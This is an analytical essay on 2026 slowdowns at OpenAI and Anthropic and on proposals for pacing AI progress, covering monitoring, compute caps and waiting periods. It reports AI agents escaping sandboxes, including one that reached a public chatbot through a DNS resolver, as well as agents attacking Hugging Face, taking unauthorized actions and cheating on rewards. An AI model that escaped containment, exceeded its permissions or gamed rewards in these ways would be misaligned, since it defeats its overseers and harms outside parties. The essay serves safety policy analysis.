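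Kokotajlo expects Plan A to work more like the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War than like a treaty that leaders sign before going home. He expects hundreds of officials on each side to be in constant contact. The wartime allies did not trust each other, and Soviet spies were inside the American atomic bomb project. They cooperated because both were more afraid of Germany than of each other, and the alliance broke up soon after Germany's defeat.

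## Whether the extra time would go to safety

Inspectors can confirm that a rival has stopped training stronger models, but stopping does not by itself lead anyone to work on alignment. A slowdown makes AI safer only if people use the time well, and before 2026 there was very little experience to show whether they would. OpenAI and Anthropic have now each slowed down twice.

During pretraining, a model learns from huge amounts of text. Later, during reinforcement learning, it tries things and gets rewards for good results.

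| Slowdown | Cause | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late July | Agents hacked another company | Reinforcement learning on the latest models | Other training | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer | Agents took unauthorized actions during tests | Riskier reinforcement learning and some security tests | Other training | Several weeks, but longer for some training |
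| OpenAI, September | Another agent got out of its test environment | Training and all use of the most capable models | Use of weaker models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; a precaution | Pretraining of the next model | Research on stronger AI | At least six weeks, until January |

### OpenAI pauses twice

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that thousands of its agents had broken out of their sandbox, a test environment meant to have no internet access. Hundreds were attacking the AI company Hugging Face. Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reported at the time. The pause lasted two weeks.

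OpenAI spent much of that time on monitoring. Its new tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and to stop the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, reports that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored. The increase is less than 20% of OpenAI's total computing power. If the tools covered half of the company's internal use of AI, for example, they would add 10% to the computing power needed for all internal use. Monitoring models is also different from researching how to align them.

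OpenAI kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. The run was still on hold on 21 August, while the company studied what Altman described to Heath as "various degrees of misalignment". This is the closest either company has come to the proposal, because OpenAI was holding back a stronger model until it understood an alignment problem.

A month later another agent escaped its sandbox. It had no direct internet access, but it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that looks up web addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. This was the first escape OpenAI had reported since it announced its security improvements on 18 August (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The sandbox still had at least one hole after a two-week pause and several more weeks of work.

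This time OpenAI set conditions for resuming training, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and then have people attack the system again to look for other gaps. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, in environments cut off from the internet, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

Conditions are better than a fixed two weeks, but OpenAI both wrote them and decided when it had met them. There may also have been other problems. The research firm Transluce had found signs that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange the same weekend, and Kahn notes that it was unclear whether OpenAI had reported everything.

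### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic disclosed its own pause around 1 September. After the July incidents, it had stopped the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, along with outside cybersecurity tests of those models. It told Axios it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Most of the training had resumed by the time of the announcement, but some high-risk training environments were still paused until staff could review them or improve the monitoring.

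The company also moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and assigned pretraining researchers to work on security and safeguards. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security goals before its members could go back to their old jobs.

This large transfer of staff is weak evidence about what companies do with a pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the transfer began in April, about three months before the incidents. Most of the people Anthropic counted came from product work, so moving them mainly delayed new features. The teams they joined do not do alignment research.

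Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses at both companies were a good first step, but he wanted them to use the extra time for serious preventive controls, "which still seem to be missing".

### Anthropic delays its next model

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of AI and "make wise use of the time we gain". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and security than it had. The delay could last longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January.

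Staff transfers during this slowdown were more useful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that in recent months dozens of technical staff had moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were in the process of moving. The first group moved indefinitely, so they do not have to return when the delay ends. Moving them also slows the work of building stronger models, which their former teams do.

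It is less clear what happened to the chips. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would now use its computing power for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replies that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. That is likely if staff are secretly pretraining a new model, but a whistleblower would have nothing to reveal if the pause merely fits the normal cycle of work.

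The delay may also have done little to hurt Anthropic's competitive position. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a third commenter points out that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn, so Anthropic probably gave up less than six weeks of its lead.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier in November, rose about 7% after the announcement. Dickens had expected stock market listings to make pauses harder, and one morning of trading doesn't disprove that. Investors may have expected the delay to barely affect the company's progress.

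### Repairs and alignment research

Most of the effort the companies have described went to security, which means keeping AI systems inside their sandboxes and preventing theft of the model weights. Less went to alignment research, which tries to build AI that would not break out even if it could.

| Slowdown | Security and monitoring | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and September | New monitoring, tighter sandboxes, offline training | Study of why the agents misbehaved |
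| Anthropic, summer | About 150 engineers, new monitoring, less internet access | Study of why the agents misbehaved |
| Anthropic, November | An unknown part of the dozens of staff moved and 100 more moving | An unknown part of the same group |

The studies of misbehaviour were useful. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after the July attack, concluded that the agents were trying to get high scores, not carrying out a long-term scheme. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. OpenAI and Anthropic both traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning environments in which a model can earn rewards by cheating. Researchers can use these findings to decide what to fix, but finding a cause is only the beginning of alignment research.

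There is no public breakdown of the November transfers by area. If 150 people moved in total and were divided equally among the four areas Amodei named, fewer than 40 would work on alignment.

Security repairs are a worthwhile use of a pause. Protecting the weights is one of the two minimum conditions in the Apollo Research essay on short timelines, and a company whose agents keep escaping can't safely give them thousands of alignment experiments to run. But a month of repairs would take up about two-thirds of a six-week pause, compared with a fifth of a five-month one. A company that does the repairs before human-level AI arrives can spend more of its lead on alignment.

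### How six weeks shrink to three days

Companies now call what they are doing "pacing". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the term to mean influencing when AI above a given capability level arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

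The delay shrinks because Anthropic postponed a training run but did not stop its research. During the six weeks, its researchers and AI agents can keep looking for better algorithms and improving existing models. The January run can use whatever they find, so it will probably produce a better model than a November run would have. Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model.

A rough calculation, much simpler than Lifland's model, shows how small that loss can be. If research would go s times as fast with the new model as with the present one, then

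days lost = 42 × (1 − 1 ÷ s).

If a new model would make research 5% faster, delaying its training run by six weeks sets research back by 2 days. For a model that would make research 8% faster, the setback is about 3 days, and for one that would double the pace, it is three weeks. Delaying a training run will therefore have more effect later, when each new model speeds up research more. Stopping all research on stronger AI for six weeks would set it back by about six weeks, whether the stop came now or later.

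Anthropic's other measure is to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days. The delays add up because each wait postpones the next model, which then has its own waiting period. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect, as does Lifland.

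| Wait after each new model | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months for 60–90 days | 126 days |

The first two columns of estimates are Lifland's and the last is Gould and Bostock's. Both sets use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent. The effect stays modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

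Lifland's figures for the longer wait are also generous, because they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count.

But these estimates leave out one advantage of a waiting period. As Amodei describes the rule, it covers only research on making AI more capable, so a company could use the new model for alignment research straight away. For those weeks, the company would use the model, its best AI researcher, only for safety work. This would be risky because nobody would have tested the model properly, and it would help only if the company gave the model enough chips.

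According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. A 14-day wait provides about 4% of a year, if one company's wait delays the whole field.

Lifland thinks even two years would be too short for researchers to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the work. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes careful companies can build AI safely.

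Delaying the run gains so few days that moving staff and chips to safety work would probably matter more. Suppose superintelligence is a year away and a tenth of Anthropic's research capacity goes to safety. Two and a half extra days would add 0.7% to the safety work done by then. Raising the safety share from 10% to 15% would add 50%, about 70 times as much. These shares are invented, but any large transfer would give a similar result.

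### What became of OpenAI's 20%

Companies have promised a larger safety share before. In 2023, OpenAI offered Leike's team 20% of its computing power. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team that month. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

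Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk quickly, because the 20% referred to the company's computing power in 2023. If the company's total computing power tripled each year, the promised amount would have fallen to about 7% of the total in 2024, 2% in 2025 and less than 1% in 2026. OpenAI also set no yearly schedule that outsiders could check.

There is little good data on the usual safety share. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues estimated that 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. This is only a rough guide to what companies do, since they publish much less of their work on making AI more capable. The 1% in Lifland's Plan D is an assumption.

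Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, which could mean a twentieth or a third. Outsiders also can't calculate the fraction from the 2026 staff transfers without knowing how many people already worked on safety, how many worked on everything else, and how much AI labour and computing power each group had.

### Limits on research chips

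The November delay failed because research on stronger AI continued. Lifland would prevent this by capping the computing power companies can use for AI research. He prefers a cap to blocking models that pass a capability threshold without better safety measures. A practical reason to favor a cap is that inspectors can count chips, while experts still disagree about how risky a particular model is.

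The 80/20 split between customers and research that Kokotajlo favours is a cap of this kind. But alignment experiments are research too, so a cap could also reduce safety work. The next table shows what might happen at a company that now uses 60% of its computing power for research and a tenth of that for safety. It assumes superintelligence is a year away without a rule, and it uses Larsen's estimate of how much cutting computing power slows a runaway.

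| Rule | Chips for stronger AI | Chips for safety | Time to superintelligence | Total safety computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 6% | 1 year | 1× |
| 80/20 split, a tenth of research for safety | 18% | 2% | 2.3 years | 0.8× |
| 80/20 split, half of research for safety | 10% | 10% | 3.7 years | 6.2× |
| No cap, half of research for safety | 30% | 30% | 1.6 years | 7.9× |

The cap alone more than doubles the time before superintelligence but slightly reduces the total computing power that goes to safety in that period. The cap is better than that total suggests, because people can use the extra time for theory and for checking results, which need few chips. But a government that wants more alignment experiments has to protect safety's share of computing power as well as limit research.

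A required share without a cap does best in the last column, but it gives people less than half as much time as a cap with the same share. If human checking limits alignment research, the extra two years are probably worth more than the extra chips. The combination in the third row is the safer choice while nobody knows whether time or chips are scarcer.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. OpenAI's broken promise suggests that such a rule should apply to current computing power, set an amount for each quarter and let someone outside the company check the records. The checker would also have to decide what counts as safety. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, could account for much of the required share without producing any new alignment research.

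### Plans and conditions for resuming

A company could also reach the pause without knowing how to use it. Publishing a research plan in advance would help prevent that. The plan could list the main experiments, the people and chips assigned to them, and the results that would lead the company to continue, wait or start again. Outsiders could point out gaps before the pause began and later check whether the company had done the work. Some details would have to stay secret, since alignment methods can also help rivals build stronger models.

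Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would make such plans easier to enforce. These outsiders would have roughly the same access as employees and could check whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as described. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Lifland supports requiring them at all leading companies. If their job included checking how a company uses its computing power, they could also answer the commenter who wondered how Anthropic's chips were used during the delay.

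A pause with conditions for resuming would not end just because its time was up. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, and its agents found another way out the following month. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has since proposed limits that developers would agree not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. If companies kept to these limits, they could build stronger models only by making progress on safety, which would give them a commercial reason to put people and chips into that work.

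Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think this would be good, but not as good as some other proposals (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). One problem is that companies could cheat, for example by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear less capable than it is.

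Pachocki also acknowledges that the limit would not cover progress made outside pretraining. That includes progress from reinforcement learning, where both companies found the problems that led to their summer pauses. A company could stay below the limit for months while its models became much more capable.

The milestone would need as much care as the limit. A company that chose its own milestone could pick one it had nearly reached, or lower it when a rival got close, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman and published on the same day as Amodei's announcement, calls for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Companies that hold both views will want a milestone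 they can reach soon, so someone else should decide whether they have reached it.
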